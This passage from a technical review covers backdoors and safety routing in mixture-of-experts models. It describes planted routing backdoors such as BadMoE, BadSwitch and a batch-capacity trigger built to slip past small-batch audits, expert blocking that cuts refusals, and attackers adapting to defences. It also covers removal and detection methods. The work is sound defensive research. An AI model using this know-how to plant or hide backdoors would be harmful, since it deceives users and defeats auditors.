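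Zou and colleagues planted a backdoor that relies on experts' capacity limits in two image models, V-MoE and Swin-MoE. They trained an early expert layer to respond to a trigger, then a later one to cancel the response. The later layer processes every patch in small batches and suppresses the backdoor, but in large batches its experts reach that limit, some patches skip them, and the backdoor takes effect. The attack succeeded 76% to 87% of the time at large batch sizes and less than 9% at small ones, with clean accuracy within 1.3 points of the unattacked models.

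This supply-chain attack requires the victim to adopt the publisher's serving settings as well as its weights. The settings reduce the later layer's capacity for large batches and make it drop the most informative patches first. Zou and colleagues argue that these settings would not look suspicious, because V-MoE's developers recommend adjusting capacity to the workload. Auditors usually test single images or small batches, where the backdoor is nearly inactive even if they have the trigger. They would need to test triggered images at the batch sizes and settings of the real service, or replace the publisher's settings with a capacity high enough that no patch is dropped.

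## What unmodified models show about rarely taken routes

Researchers planted the backdoors described so far. Ordinary training could also leave unwanted behaviour in some experts if they seldom run on the texts that developers use for safety training. Most studies of this possibility compare how often a model refuses harmful requests before and after researchers change its routing.

### How evenly clean models use their experts

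Siddiky's *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts* recorded Mixtral's routing on ten benign and ten harmful prompts. If the model used its 256 experts equally, it would take 205 of them to account for 80% of selections. The busiest 176 accounted for that share on the benign prompts, and the busiest 174 on the harmful ones.

On benign prompts, Mixtral's busiest expert received 27.6% of its layer's selections. Each token selects two experts per layer, so that expert ran for about 55% of tokens, compared with an even share of 25%. The 27 least-used experts together received about 5% of all selections, so each ran for about 12% of tokens on average. Few experts were therefore close to idle, even on this small sample. Use was less even within individual prompts, where the least-used 46 or so experts together received 5% of selections. Averaging over ten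 prompts evens out use because the least-used experts differ from prompt to prompt.

*SAFEX* (Lai, Liao and colleagues, 2025) found that selections were more concentrated on certain experts in DeepSeek-MoE than in Mixtral. Selection counts can overstate an expert's influence, however. According to *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?* (2026), the earlier study MoE Lens found that the output of the highest-weighted expert alone closely approximates that of the full set. An expert often selected with the lowest weight may therefore contribute little.

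Expert usage seems to differ much less between benign and harmful requests than between the general instructions and dialogue summaries in the earlier OLMoE measurements. Siddiky classified 22 of Mixtral's 256 experts as used more for benign prompts, 18 as used more for harmful ones, and the other 216 as shared. For each of the 40 experts that were not shared, the share of the layer's selections differed by at least five percentage points between the two groups. Siddiky chose that threshold after inspecting the data. Each group had only ten prompts, so some of the 40 differences probably reflect the prompts' particular wording.

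Siddiky also ranked experts by the gradients of their router weights, which measure how much a small change in the routing would affect the model's prediction error. Eight of the top ten were the same for benign and harmful prompts, all in the last four layers. When experts were ranked by usage, only three of the top ten were the same for both kinds of prompt. The top experts differ between the two rankings, so usage is a poor guide to an expert's importance.

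### Refusals that depend on a few experts

Lai and colleagues looked for experts that help a model refuse. They compared plain harmful requests with jailbreaks, which are the same requests reworded to get past a model's safety training. For each kind, they drew repeated samples and kept only the experts that were among the most used in every sample. They treated the experts kept for the plain requests but not for the jailbreaks as candidates for controlling refusal.

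The researchers then stopped the router from choosing these candidates. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests refused, with rates on jailbreaks in the last column for comparison.

| Model | Experts blocked | Share of routed experts | Refusals before | Refusals after | Refusals of jailbreaks, nothing blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 12 | 0.2 | 93.6 | 71.6 | 45.2 |
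| Qwen1.5-MoE | 5 | 0.3 | 87.4 | 65.0 | 52.0 |
| DeepSeek-MoE | 5 | 0.3 | 85.2 | 64.4 | 52.4 |
| Mixtral | 2 | 0.8 | 70.8 | 51.2 | 47.0 |

Blocking less than 1% of the experts caused a large drop of 20 to 22 points, but about three-quarters of the refusals survived in every model. Lai and colleagues therefore overstate their result when they say that safety relies heavily on these experts. The candidates were also among the experts that plain harmful requests used most, so the experts that matter for refusal in these models are on a commonly used route, which jailbreaks tend to bypass.

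Blocking any busy expert might damage a model enough to reduce refusals. In a second experiment on the Qwen3 model, the nearest thing to a control, Lai and colleagues chose 15 experts without the repeated sampling. Blocking those experts lowered refusals by only 7 points, so the choice of experts matters.

Siddiky's suppression tests on Mixtral give weaker results. Suppressing the five experts that benign prompts favoured most, measured by usage, cut refusals from 24 to 14 out of 100 harmful prompts. Suppressing the top five by gradient cut them from 34 to 22. The two starting figures come from separate runs of the unmodified model. They differ by ten refusals, which is as large as the drop in the first test.

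Changes in individual responses are more informative than the totals. In the first test, 18 refusals turned into compliance and 8 responses changed the other way. If suppression had no effect, a split at least that uneven would occur about 8% of the time. In the second test, the split was 15 to 3, and one at least that uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The gradient-based result is therefore fairly solid, though it was not compared with the effect of suppressing five randomly chosen experts.

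Siddiky suppressed experts that benign prompts favour, while Lai and colleagues blocked experts that harmful requests use heavily, yet refusals fell in both cases. Refusal may depend on many experts that each contribute a little. *Reading, Not Manipulating* (2026) supports this view for two models that process images and text, Qwen3-VL and Kimi-VL, where routing signals associated with refusal are spread across layers and experts.

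Researchers have also tried suppressing experts to make models safer. SteerMoE, a 2025 method from Fayyaz and co-authors, lowers the router scores of experts that run more often on unsafe prompts. In *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026), Liang, Wang and colleagues tested SteerMoE against three kinds of jailbreak on OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The method raised the share of harmless responses by only two to four percentage points.

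Apart from Siddiky's gradient ranking, these methods look for experts that run more often on one kind of prompt than on another. *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) states the assumption that an expert responsible for much of a model's refusal behaviour should show a large difference in routing frequency between harmful and harmless prompts. This assumption can fail because an expert can run equally often on both and produce very different outputs, just as a backdoored expert can process clean text without revealing its backdoor.

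### Unsafe routes under outside control

In *Sparse Models, Sparse Safety* (ICML 2026), Jiang, Huang and colleagues searched for "unsafe routes", choices of experts that turn a model's safe answer into a harmful one. They first scored how much each layer's router matters for safety. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, masking five routers raised the attack success rate more than fourfold, to 79%. A more detailed search, which adjusted the routing for each token and layer, succeeded 90% of the time on one set of harmful requests and 98% on another, averaged over four model families.

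These rates show that a safety-trained model's weights can still produce harmful answers, but they don't measure how often the model's own router would choose the routes that lead to them. For each token, DeepSeek-V2-Lite picks six of 64 experts in each of 26 layers, which gives 74,974,368 possible sets per layer. Someone who can search through those combinations has many ways to steer the computation, and the model may never take the resulting route by itself. Blocking experts has a similar problem, because the remaining experts receive tokens that the router would normally send elsewhere.

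Jiang, Huang and colleagues warn that such routing changes "may naturally occur". Confirming this would require prompts that the unmodified router sends along an unsafe route, and a test of whether that route causes the harmful answer. Jailbreaks provide only part of this evidence. They work under standard inference, and Lai and colleagues found that they change which experts the model uses most. But rewording a request changes the vectors that every part of the model processes, so the shift in routing may be a side effect rather than the cause of the harmful answer.

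It is also unclear whether sparse routing makes jailbreaks more effective. Lai and colleagues report that jailbreaks lowered refusals by 48.4 points in Qwen3-30B-A3B and by 27.8 points in Qwen3-32B, a dense model from the same family. The dense model uses about ten times as many parameters for each token, which could explain the gap. In Mixtral, another mixture-of-experts model, refusals fell by 23.8 points, less than in the dense Qwen model.

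### The alignment shortcut

If some experts remain unsafe after safety training, the training itself may be the reason. Suppose a harmful prompt activates expert A, whose output favours compliance, and expert B, whose output favours refusal. Training the model to refuse can change A's weights or lower A's router score. Once the score is low enough for another expert to replace A, A receives no more gradient from such prompts and keeps its unsafe behaviour. The model now refuses these prompts, but an input that still reaches A may get a harmful answer.

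Liang and colleagues call this an alignment shortcut. To look for it, they fine-tuned all of OLMoE's parameters to refuse jailbreaks, then forced the fine-tuned model to use the original model's choice of experts while processing each prompt. They let it use its own routing while writing the answer. They repeated the test with a model trained by their own method, RASA. The table gives the percentage of harmless responses.

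| Jailbreak method | Original model | Full fine-tuning | Full fine-tuning, original routes | RASA | RASA, original routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlipAttack | 47 | 99 | 61 | 100 | 94 |
| DeepInception | 10 | 100 | 54 | 100 | 96 |
| Persuasion | 24 | 100 | 55 | 100 | 96 |

Full fine-tuning kept only a quarter to a half of its improvement when the model used its original routes. Liang and colleagues conclude that most of the apparent safety came from changed routing, though they accept that fine-tuning also repaired some experts.

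The test probably overstates the effect of the shortcut. Full fine-tuning adjusts the attention steps, router and experts together, so forcing the old routes on the new model mismatches parts that had adapted to one another. RASA is designed to change routing very little, so the old routes disrupt it less. The fully fine-tuned model also used the suspect experts on jailbreaks only 15% to 18% less often than the original did, so if those experts are the source of the harmful answers, the router had hardly learned to avoid them.

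RASA is meant to close off the shortcut by training experts and routers in turn. It uses pairs of prompts with the same harmful aim: a plain request that the model refuses and a jailbreak that succeeds. It selects the experts that run more often on the jailbreak, freezes the routers, and trains only those experts to refuse. It then freezes the experts and trains the routers to route the jailbreak like the plain request.

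Liang and colleagues ran two further tests on OLMoE to check whether the improvement came from the selected experts. Restoring those experts to their original weights cut the share of harmless responses from 100% to 31%. Restoring the same number of random experts left it at 92%, but that comparison was bound to favour RASA, because the method had never changed most of the experts in a random draw. In the second, more convincing test, they copied only the repaired experts into the original model and left the routers unchanged, which raised the share from 10% to 74%.

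In OLMoE, RASA selected between 234 and 265 of the 1,024 experts over the course of training, with 86% to 96% of its selections in the first four layers. Those layers have only 256 experts, so RASA may have retrained most of them, which looks more like repairing a section of the network than finding a few dangerous experts. Liang and colleagues attribute the concentration in early layers to routing that varies more from batch to batch there, since the average difference between jailbreaks and plain requests was similar at every depth.

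It is also unclear whether these experts are seldom used. Liang and colleagues give the experts' activation rate on jailbreaks as 1.1% to 3.1%, but they do not specify in the main text whether this is a share of each layer's selections or a share of tokens. As a share of selections, it is close to the 1.6% that each expert would have if all were used equally. As a share of tokens, it is far below the equal-use rate of 12.5%, and the unsafe behaviour would be on rarely taken routes.

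Repairing the experts used by one jailbreak did not reliably protect against others. After training on Persuasion alone, Qwen3-30B-A3B gave harmless responses to every Persuasion prompt but to only 0% and 6% of prompts using the other two jailbreaks, about the same as before. Training on all three raised the share to 100% for each, but it also increased refusals of harmless requests that merely sound sensitive, from 5% to 24%. Full fine-tuning raised such refusals to between 50% and 97%.

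Liang and colleagues also attacked the models with prompts optimised to get a harmful answer while avoiding the repaired experts. The attack changes only the input, so the router selects experts as it normally would. It succeeded 85% of the time on the original OLMoE, 60% after full fine-tuning and 12% after RASA. The 60% success rate is the best evidence here that unsafe behaviour can survive safety training and remain reachable under standard inference, although the wording of the prompts, rather than the route, may explain part of it.

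### Routing drift after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning for some other purpose can also disturb the routes that harmful requests take. Kim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment*, measure this as "safety routing drift". If the original router gives expert i a probability $p_i$ on a harmful prompt, and the router in the fine-tuned model gives it $q_i$, the drift is

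$$d = \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The drift is zero if nothing changes. With two experts, a move from 50:50 to 40:60 gives a drift of 0.02, and a move from 50:50 to 10:90 gives 0.51.

Kim, Song and colleagues fine-tuned OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, either on ordinary instructions or on dialogue summaries mixed with 500 harmful examples. In both cases, routing drift grew throughout training, and the models became more harmful as it grew. Drift and harmfulness rose more with the harmful examples, but even the ordinary instructions made the models noticeably less safe. The paper shows the size of the drift only in charts. For comparison, Liang and colleagues' full fine-tuning of OLMoE for safety changed the routing of jailbreaks by 0.02 to 0.05 on the same type of measure.

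In these experiments, Kim, Song and colleagues applied LoRA only to the attention layers. The router weights stayed the same, so the drift came only from changes in the vectors that reached the routers. A defender therefore can't conclude that a model's routing matches the original's just because its router weights do.

During fine-tuning, the proposed remedy, SafeMoE, periodically compares the model's routing on 100 harmful instructions with the original model's and trains the model to reduce the difference. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that received an unsafe answer. The first three models were fine-tuned on dialogue summarisation data that included 500 harmful examples, and the other five on 500 harmful examples alone.

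| Model | Before fine-tuning | After ordinary fine-tuning | After fine-tuning with SafeMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 0 | 62 | 5 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 3 | 49 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0 | 70 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2 | 84 | 7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 | 67 | 4 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 2 | 83 | 2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 7 | 79 | 3 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 7 | 78 | 8 |

The penalty lowered summary scores by at most about one point and added about 2% to OLMoE's training time. It was less effective on another task, writing database queries, where OLMoE still gave unsafe answers to 17% of requests, down from 64%.

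These are strong results for a defence, but they leave the role of the experts uncertain. Drift and harmfulness both rise during training, so they would be expected to correlate. The penalty gives better evidence because it intervenes on routing, but it does so by changing the attention steps. Keeping the vectors on harmful prompts close to their original values might preserve refusals even if the choice of experts were unimportant. Comparing SafeMoE with an equally strong penalty on the vectors themselves would help separate the two explanations.

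The two lines of work also locate safety-relevant routing in different layers. Kim, Song and colleagues found the largest drift in OLMoE's upper layers, and penalising only the upper half worked about as well as penalising every layer. RASA selected experts almost entirely from the first four of the same model's 16 layers. The first study measured the effect of fine-tuning and the second the difference between jailbreaks and plain requests, but neither supports the idea that unsafe behaviour resides in a single place.

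SafeMoE preserves a model's existing safety but does little to improve it. When Liang and colleagues tested it against jailbreaks, the share of harmless responses rose by only six to eight percentage points in OLMoE and four to eight in Qwen3-30B-A3B.

Sparse routing might limit how far bad behaviour spreads. *Emergent Misalignment in Mixture-of-Experts Models* describes fine-tuning gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral on insecure code and unsafe medical advice, then testing them for misbehaviour on unrelated subjects. The sparser models misbehaved less. With only three models compared, differences in size or original training could also explain this result.

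### Routing backdoors outside the laboratory

None of these studies reports a routing backdoor in a public or deployed model. Researchers built all the routing backdoors described in the earlier sections. Wang and colleagues cite a probable backdoor on Hugging Face, which is evidence that people publish tampered models but not that anyone has hidden behaviour in a model's routing.

The lack of a reported backdoor is only weak evidence that none exists, because these studies did not test for one. They measured responses to openly harmful requests and published types of jailbreak, and a model could refuse all of those and still have a backdoor with a secret trigger. Unusual routing would not prove that a model has a backdoor either, since Kim, Song and colleagues found that even fine-tuning on harmless data shifts a model's routing on harmful prompts.

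## Tests of removing a planted behaviour

A user who suspects a downloaded model but does not know the trigger can still try to remove the backdoor by cleaning the inputs or changing the model. Most methods for this come from research on dense models. Two groups, Wang and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues, each tested some of these methods on their own attacks, so neither had much reason to adjust a defence until it worked.

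### General defences

Wang and colleagues tried six defences on Mixtral. ONION, the word filter from the earlier trigger tests, deletes words that make an input less fluent. Clean fine-tuning tries to remove the backdoor by training the model further on examples without the trigger. Pruning sets some weights to zero, usually the smallest, because a backdoor may depend on weights that ordinary inputs hardly use. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, and the rounding may weaken the response to the trigger. Changed decoding uses a different rule to pick each next token, without altering the weights. CROW trains the model to keep its internal vectors consistent between layers, since a trigger tends to disturb them.

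The table gives attack success rates in per cent on the insult task. The last column is the BadMoE model's helpfulness score on clean prompts, from 1 to 10. BadEdit is an older attack that rewrites weights directly, here in every routed expert of one layer.

| Defence | BadNets | VPI | Sleeper | BadEdit | BadMoE | Helpfulness (BadMoE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.5 | 96.5 | 99.0 | 57.5 | 100.0 | 5.89 |
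| ONION | 36.5 | 46.5 | 67.0 | 36.0 | 96.0 | 5.08 |
| Clean fine-tuning | 90.0 | 76.0 | 86.5 | 0.5 | 98.5 | 5.96 |
| Pruning | 82.0 | 19.5 | 11.0 | 0.0 | 85.5 | 5.50 |
| Quantization | 97.5 | 98.5 | 99.0 | 82.0 | 99.0 | 5.90 |
| Changed decoding | 94.5 | 95.5 | 98.0 | 49.0 | 98.0 | 5.64 |
| CROW | 34.0 | 0.0 | 36.0 | 0.0 | 81.5 | 5.31 |

After the removal attempts, BadMoE still succeeded between 81.5% and 99.0% of the time. CROW reduced BadMoE's success rate the most, and it stopped VPI completely. CROW also cut BadEdit's success rate to 0.0%, but this doesn't count as a successful removal because the model's helpfulness fell to 1.00, the lowest possible score. Each figure comes from a single training run per attack on one task, so differences of a few points mean little.

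Pruning cut Sleeper to 11.0% but BadNets only to 82.0%. According to *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), most earlier pruning defences were designed for classifiers, where the aim is to correct a flipped label. The insult task involves free text instead.

BadMoE's attacker prepares for only one of the six defences, ONION, by favouring fluent strings in the trigger search. This helps less on OLMoE than on Mixtral. In a separate comparison over three runs, ONION reduced BadMoE's success rate by 1 point on Mixtral and 18.5 points on OLMoE. It reduced a fixed trigger's success rate by 61.5 points on Mixtral and 56.5 points on OLMoE.

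Wang and colleagues attribute the failure of fine-tuning, pruning and CROW to the few corrections that seldom-used experts receive. But in their main comparison, BadNets, VPI and Sleeper trained the same two experts as BadMoE. If the defence tests used those models, the choice of experts can't explain why pruning left BadMoE at 85.5% and Sleeper at 11.0%. The attacks were meant to differ in their triggers, so BadMoE's trigger may produce a stronger response that takes more damage to erase.

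In a tougher test, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the backdoored Mixtral on 4,000 clean Alpaca examples for three epochs (passes through the data). The attack still succeeded 92.5% of the time. Clean examples never contain the trigger, so this training never penalises the model for how it responds to the trigger. The test used LoRA, and if the LoRA additions were only in the attention layers, the experts altered by the attack could not have changed at all. Wang and colleagues did not test fine-tuning all the weights, which would be a more demanding check.

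### The same defences on a dense model

Backdoors can also survive these defences in models without sparse routing. In *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, Li and Kim (2026) planted a BadNets backdoor in Mistral-7B, a dense relative of Mixtral, that made the model insult its users. Before any defence, the attack worked every time. When the defender could change all the weights, it still worked 98.7% of the time after clean fine-tuning, 78.7% after pruning, 89.1% after quantization and 97.5% after CROW.

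An ordinary backdoor in a dense model therefore survived general defences about as well as BadMoE did in Mixtral, so BadMoE's high success rates after those defences are poor evidence that its choice of experts protects it. Small differences between the two experiments are uninformative because they used different training data and may have applied the defences at different strengths.

Li and Kim also question why CROW works. Its original version trains LoRA adapters with a learning rate of 0.001, five to ten times the usual rate. At ordinary rates, CROW left attack success relatively high, while plain fine-tuning at CROW's rate reduced it considerably. If Wang and colleagues kept the original setting, some of CROW's advantage over clean fine-tuning on Mixtral may also come from the higher learning rate.

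### BadSwitch after filtering and retraining

Zhao and colleagues tested BadSwitch on Switch Transformer against ONION and against retraining part of the model on clean data. Each cell gives the attack success rate followed by clean accuracy, in per cent.

| Task | No defence | ONION | Clean retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 90.4 / 86.8 | 79.2 / 90.1 | 74.6 / 88.9 |
| AGNews | 99.5 / 91.5 | 94.1 / 87.2 | 92.6 / 89.5 |
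| C4 | 96.4 / 88.9 | 70.0 / 96.7 | 87.5 / 71.4 |
| ELI5 | 80.0 / 100.0 | 65.0 / 96.7 | 68.1 / 83.6 |

The backdoor weakened but survived both defences on all four tasks. The success rate quoted in the abstract, for AGNews with ONION, is the highest after either defence. On the free-text tasks, ONION reduced the success rate to 70% or less. Retraining damaged the model on those tasks more than it weakened the backdoor, lowering clean accuracy by 16 to 17 points.

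These results are hard to interpret without other attacks for comparison. On SST-2, BadSwitch's success rate varied by as much as 20 points between training passes with no defence, more than either defence reduced it. It is also unclear whether the rule that confines triggered inputs to chosen experts was active during the tests. If it was, the tests assumed an attacker who also ran the service.

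ONION's weak effect is surprising because BadSwitch's triggers are not fluent. Wang and colleagues measured a perplexity of 2,259 to 2,878 for SST-2 sentences with a BadSwitch trigger, compared with 847 for SST-2 sentences without one. In an example Zhao and colleagues give, the attacker also alters characters throughout the text. This may explain the weak effect, since a filter that deletes a few odd words would leave most of those changes in place.

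### Deleting or bypassing seldom-used experts

Wang and colleagues also designed two defences specifically for mixture-of-experts models. Both rely on expert usage measured on clean text, and neither requires the trigger, a trusted reference or knowledge of which layer the attacker altered.

In every layer with experts, the deletion defence removes those whose usage falls below a cut-off. The rerouting defence keeps all the weights but stops the router from choosing the least-used experts in each layer, two in Mixtral and eight in OLMoE, so affected tokens go to the highest-scoring experts that remain. The defender ranks the experts on 100 clean prompts. The table gives the results for BadMoE's insult backdoor, with summary quality on SAMSum in ROUGE-1 and accuracy on Amazon product classification in per cent.

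| Model | Defence | Attack success (%) | Helpfulness | Summary score | Product accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | None | 100.0 | 5.89 | 38.22 | 74.83 |
| Mixtral | Deletion | 0.0 | 3.27 | 29.81 | 46.33 |
| Mixtral | Rerouting | 18.0 | 5.30 | 35.98 | 56.33 |
| OLMoE | None | 100.0 | 5.43 | 31.56 | 52.00 |
| OLMoE | Deletion | 0.0 | 2.93 | 5.90 | 24.00 |
| OLMoE | Rerouting | 0.5 | 4.47 | 22.09 | 47.00 |

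Deleting experts stopped the attack but ruined both models, largely because of the cut-offs used. These were 25% of tokens for Mixtral and 12.5% for OLMoE, the usage each expert would have under an even load, so the defence deleted every expert with below-average use. For example, if the eight experts in a Mixtral layer ran for 50, 35, 27, 24, 20, 18, 14 and 12% of tokens, the layer would keep only the first three. The result therefore provides little evidence about the damage from deleting only the two or three least-used experts.

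OLMoE's summary score fell from 31.56 to 5.90, and its expert usage may explain the drop. In one layer, the two experts it used most on SAMSum ran for only 4.5% and 9.9% of tokens on Alpaca, so a defender who measured usage on Alpaca would have deleted both.

Rerouting did much less damage. On Mixtral, rerouting and CROW left the model about equally helpful (5.30 and 5.31), but rerouting reduced attack success to 18.0%, compared with 81.5% for CROW. A defence that uses the expert structure can therefore reduce attack success far more than a general one, with a similar loss of helpfulness. Helpfulness is the only measure of damage in this comparison, however, and rerouting also cut Mixtral's accuracy on product classification by 18.5 points.

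### Why the number of experts matters

The number of experts affects how much of the computation changes when tokens are rerouted. In the Mixtral layer that Wang and colleagues examined, the two altered experts ran for about 20% and 22% of clean tokens. The router in that layer makes 200 expert selections per 100 tokens, so blocking both experts would redirect about 42 selections, or 21%. In OLMoE, the router makes 800 selections per 100 tokens. If the eight blocked experts each ran for 2% of tokens, blocking them would redirect 16 selections, or 2%.

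A large pool of experts also lets the defender tolerate errors in ranking. The defender and the attacker may rank experts differently because they measure usage on different prompts. Blocking eight of OLMoE's 64 experts still catches an altered expert that the defender ranks sixth from the bottom, whereas blocking two of Mixtral's eight works only if the altered experts are exactly the bottom two. At least one of Mixtral's altered experts probably escaped the block, since silencing both had stopped the attack in the causal tests. Deleting every expert below 25% also reduced the attack's success to zero.

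Wang and colleagues conclude that Mixtral lost more performance to rerouting than OLMoE because Mixtral has fewer experts. Their figures support this only for product classification. OLMoE lost more helpfulness than Mixtral (0.96 points against 0.59), and its summary score fell further (9.5 points against 2.2). A larger number of experts reduces the number of redirected tokens, but those tokens may need the particular experts that the defender has blocked.

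### An attacker who avoids the least-used experts

Deletion and rerouting both rely on the altered experts being among the least used. Wang and colleagues call the defences "adaptive" because the defences were adapted to BadMoE, but they did not test them against an attacker who had adapted in response.

Such an attacker could plant the backdoor in busy experts to escape the defence. On the insult task, this lowered BadMoE's success by about 5 points on OLMoE and 13 on Mixtral, before any defence. That loss is small compared with the effect of the defence, which would otherwise reduce success to 0.5% or 18.0%.

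The OLMoE backdoor planted in the two experts used most on SAMSum worked almost every time. Rerouting blocks only the eight least-used experts, and neither of these two was in that group on Alpaca, so a defender who ranked experts on that dataset would leave both in use. The defender could block more experts, but each additional one reduces performance further, and the attacker can again choose busier ones.

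### Restoring experts from a trusted reference

A defender with a trusted reference can replace suspect experts instead of deleting them. In the causal tests on BadMoE, restoring the two altered experts stopped the attack. When the researchers restored two other experts instead, 196 to 199 of 200 attacks still succeeded. The repair works only if the defender picks the altered experts or restores enough experts to include them.

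This requires a clean copy of the model the attacker started from, with the same layers and the experts in the same order. The defender also has to trust that copy. For a republished version of Mixtral or OLMoE, the obvious choice is the developer's release. No such copy is available if the developer never published an earlier checkpoint or if the original release contained the backdoor.

The defender must also have a reason to keep the suspect model, since replacing all its weights would give back the original. Restoring selected experts makes sense when the republished model has a useful new ability and the backdoor is in different weights from that ability. BadMoE fits these conditions unusually well because the attacker changes only two experts and the attention layers. The causal test measured attack success but not how well the repaired models did their normal work.

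An attacker who expected this repair could spread the changes across more experts. BadMoE doesn't need to be confined to two experts, since training all of them with a routing-aware trigger gave success rates of 96.3% on Mixtral and 99.8% on OLMoE. The defender would then have to restore many more experts and might lose the new ability as well.

Wang and colleagues also discuss partial repairs, by mixing each expert's weights with the original weights or by limiting the size of expert outputs. A limit might work well on DeepSeek-MoE, where the trigger made one altered expert's typical output about 15 times as large. In Mixtral, the largest increase was twofold, so the limit would have to be much tighter and could affect ordinary text. An attacker could also train the expert to produce smaller outputs that point in a more effective direction.

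### Repairs that need no reference

Li and Kim developed a method for defenders who have neither the trigger nor a clean copy of the model. The defender plants new backdoors in the suspect model to learn which weights tend to carry them. In each of six rounds, the defender makes two copies of the model, training one on 500 clean examples and the other on the same examples plus poisoned versions of them. The trigger, the unwanted behaviour and the clean examples change each round.

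Subtracting one copy's weights from the other's cancels most of the effect of ordinary training. If $d_{i,j}$ is the difference for unit j in round i, V is the number of rounds and $a_j$ measures how well the differences agree in direction across rounds, the unit's score is

$$s_j = \frac{1}{V} \sum_{i=1}^{V} \|d_{i,j}\| + \lambda \, a_j$$

with λ = 0.01. The defender resets the highest-scoring units in the feed-forward networks and then fine-tunes the model on about 200 clean examples to repair the damage. In one test, ranking by size alone left 10.3% of attacks successful, and the full score left 10.7%. Ranking by agreement alone left 77.0%, so the size of the differences did most of the work, although the full score preserved the model's general abilities slightly better.

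The method performed much better than the general defences. With access to all the weights of LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, Li and Kim reduced the average success of five attacks on the refusal task from 82.0% to 6.7%. On the 13-billion-parameter version, the average fell from 84.8% to 26.5%. But the choice of practice behaviours matters. Scores learned from insult backdoors reduced the success of a refusal backdoor only from 98.8% to 84.3%.

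All of these models are dense, and the attacks were not designed to evade the method. In a mixture-of-experts model, the router would determine which experts learned the practice backdoors. These might not be the experts that contain the real backdoor, particularly if the attacker had searched for a trigger that is routed to rarely used experts. Testing the method on a BadMoE model would show how serious this problem is.

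The same experiments help explain why restoring two experts works so well against BadMoE. In a backdoored LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, Li and Kim undid the poisoned changes to the feed-forward networks in a run of consecutive layers. To remove the backdoor, they had to do this in at least 12 layers, or in four to six if they also undid the changes to attention. Training had stored the link between trigger and response many times over. BadMoE trains experts in only one layer, so the defender has far less to undo.

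*DUP* (Hu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) instead starts by detecting triggered inputs while the model is in use. It then trains a copy of the model to answer the flagged inputs differently from the original while still answering clean examples correctly. The method therefore can't remove a backdoor until an attacker has used it and the detector has flagged the input. Hu and colleagues report that it resists attackers who train the model to make triggered inputs look normal internally. They tested it on classification with four dense models.

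*SEAL* (2026) does use the mixture-of-experts structure in its defence, strengthening safety through the shared experts in four models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. Its evaluation covers harmful requests, jailbreaks and harmful fine-tuning, but not planted triggers. A safer shared expert might counteract an altered routed expert, since the layer adds their outputs, but the altered weights would remain. Mixtral and OLMoE have no shared experts, so the method would not apply to them as they stand.

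### Training that confines behaviour to a removable part

A developer can also prepare for removal during training. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, control which weights each training example is allowed to change. For an example x, the update to the weights θ is

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta \, m(x) \odot \nabla L(x)$$

where η is the learning rate, ∇L(x) is the gradient of the training error, and m(x) is a list of multipliers, one for each weight. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying the two lists item by item. If the developer wants to confine knowledge of a dangerous subject, m(x) can be 1 for a chosen part of the network and 0 elsewhere whenever the text concerns that subject. Deleting the chosen part after training should then remove most of the knowledge.

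A mixture-of-experts model has separable parts, but ordinary training doesn't let a developer control which parts learn from which examples. The router learns where to send each token based on the training objective, regardless of which examples the developer considers unwanted. Every example also changes the attention layers. Gradient routing would let a developer confine the updates from suspicious text to one expert.

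Gradient routing is difficult to apply to poisoned examples because they carry no label. Cloud and colleagues found that it confines abilities even when the developer applies it to only a limited part of the relevant data. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) develops gradient routing into a method called Selective Gradient Masking and measures how much knowledge from examples the developer missed leaks into other weights. The leakage was minimal in an artificial two-language dataset. Selective Gradient Masking also removed biology knowledge from a model trained on Wikipedia with less damage to other knowledge than data filtering or earlier forms of gradient routing, but it makes training less efficient.

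These results are encouraging, but the missed examples about biology resemble the ones that the developer labelled. A poisoned document might share only the trigger with other suspicious text, so its effects could easily spread elsewhere in the model. *Beyond Data Filtering* tests an opponent who fine-tunes the finished model to bring back the removed knowledge, and the method withstands this better than removal after training does. That opponent has a different task from someone who writes poisoned documents to avoid the developer's labels. The developer must also control the training, so the method does not protect against a republisher who adds a backdoor later.

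## Tests of detecting a planted behaviour

Someone who downloads a republished model wasn't involved in its training, so they have to look for a backdoor in the finished model. A customer of an online service can test only the model's outputs, but anyone with the checkpoint can also read the weights and record every routing decision. If the original model is public, they can compare the republished version with it. The proofs that some backdoors are undetectable depend on special assumptions, so they don't show how well ordinary tests work on models like Mixtral.

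### Testing outputs alone

A test by Wang and colleagues suggests that an auditor who sends the model ordinary prompts and looks for odd answers would rarely expose BadMoE. Across 2,464 inputs without a trigger, the attacker's insult appeared only once, when DeepSeek-MoE was given a news article. Mixtral and OLMoE never produced it, and their true rate on similar text is probably below 0.16%. An insult in reply to a question about a news topic would be a strong clue, but the auditor would have to find it among thousands of normal answers.

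BAIT, a scanner that Shen and co-authors published in 2025, uses the probability a model assigns to each possible next token. A model trained to produce a fixed response should continue it with unusual confidence once it is given the first token. BAIT therefore tries different first tokens and gives the model a Q-score, with 0.9 as the threshold for suspicion.

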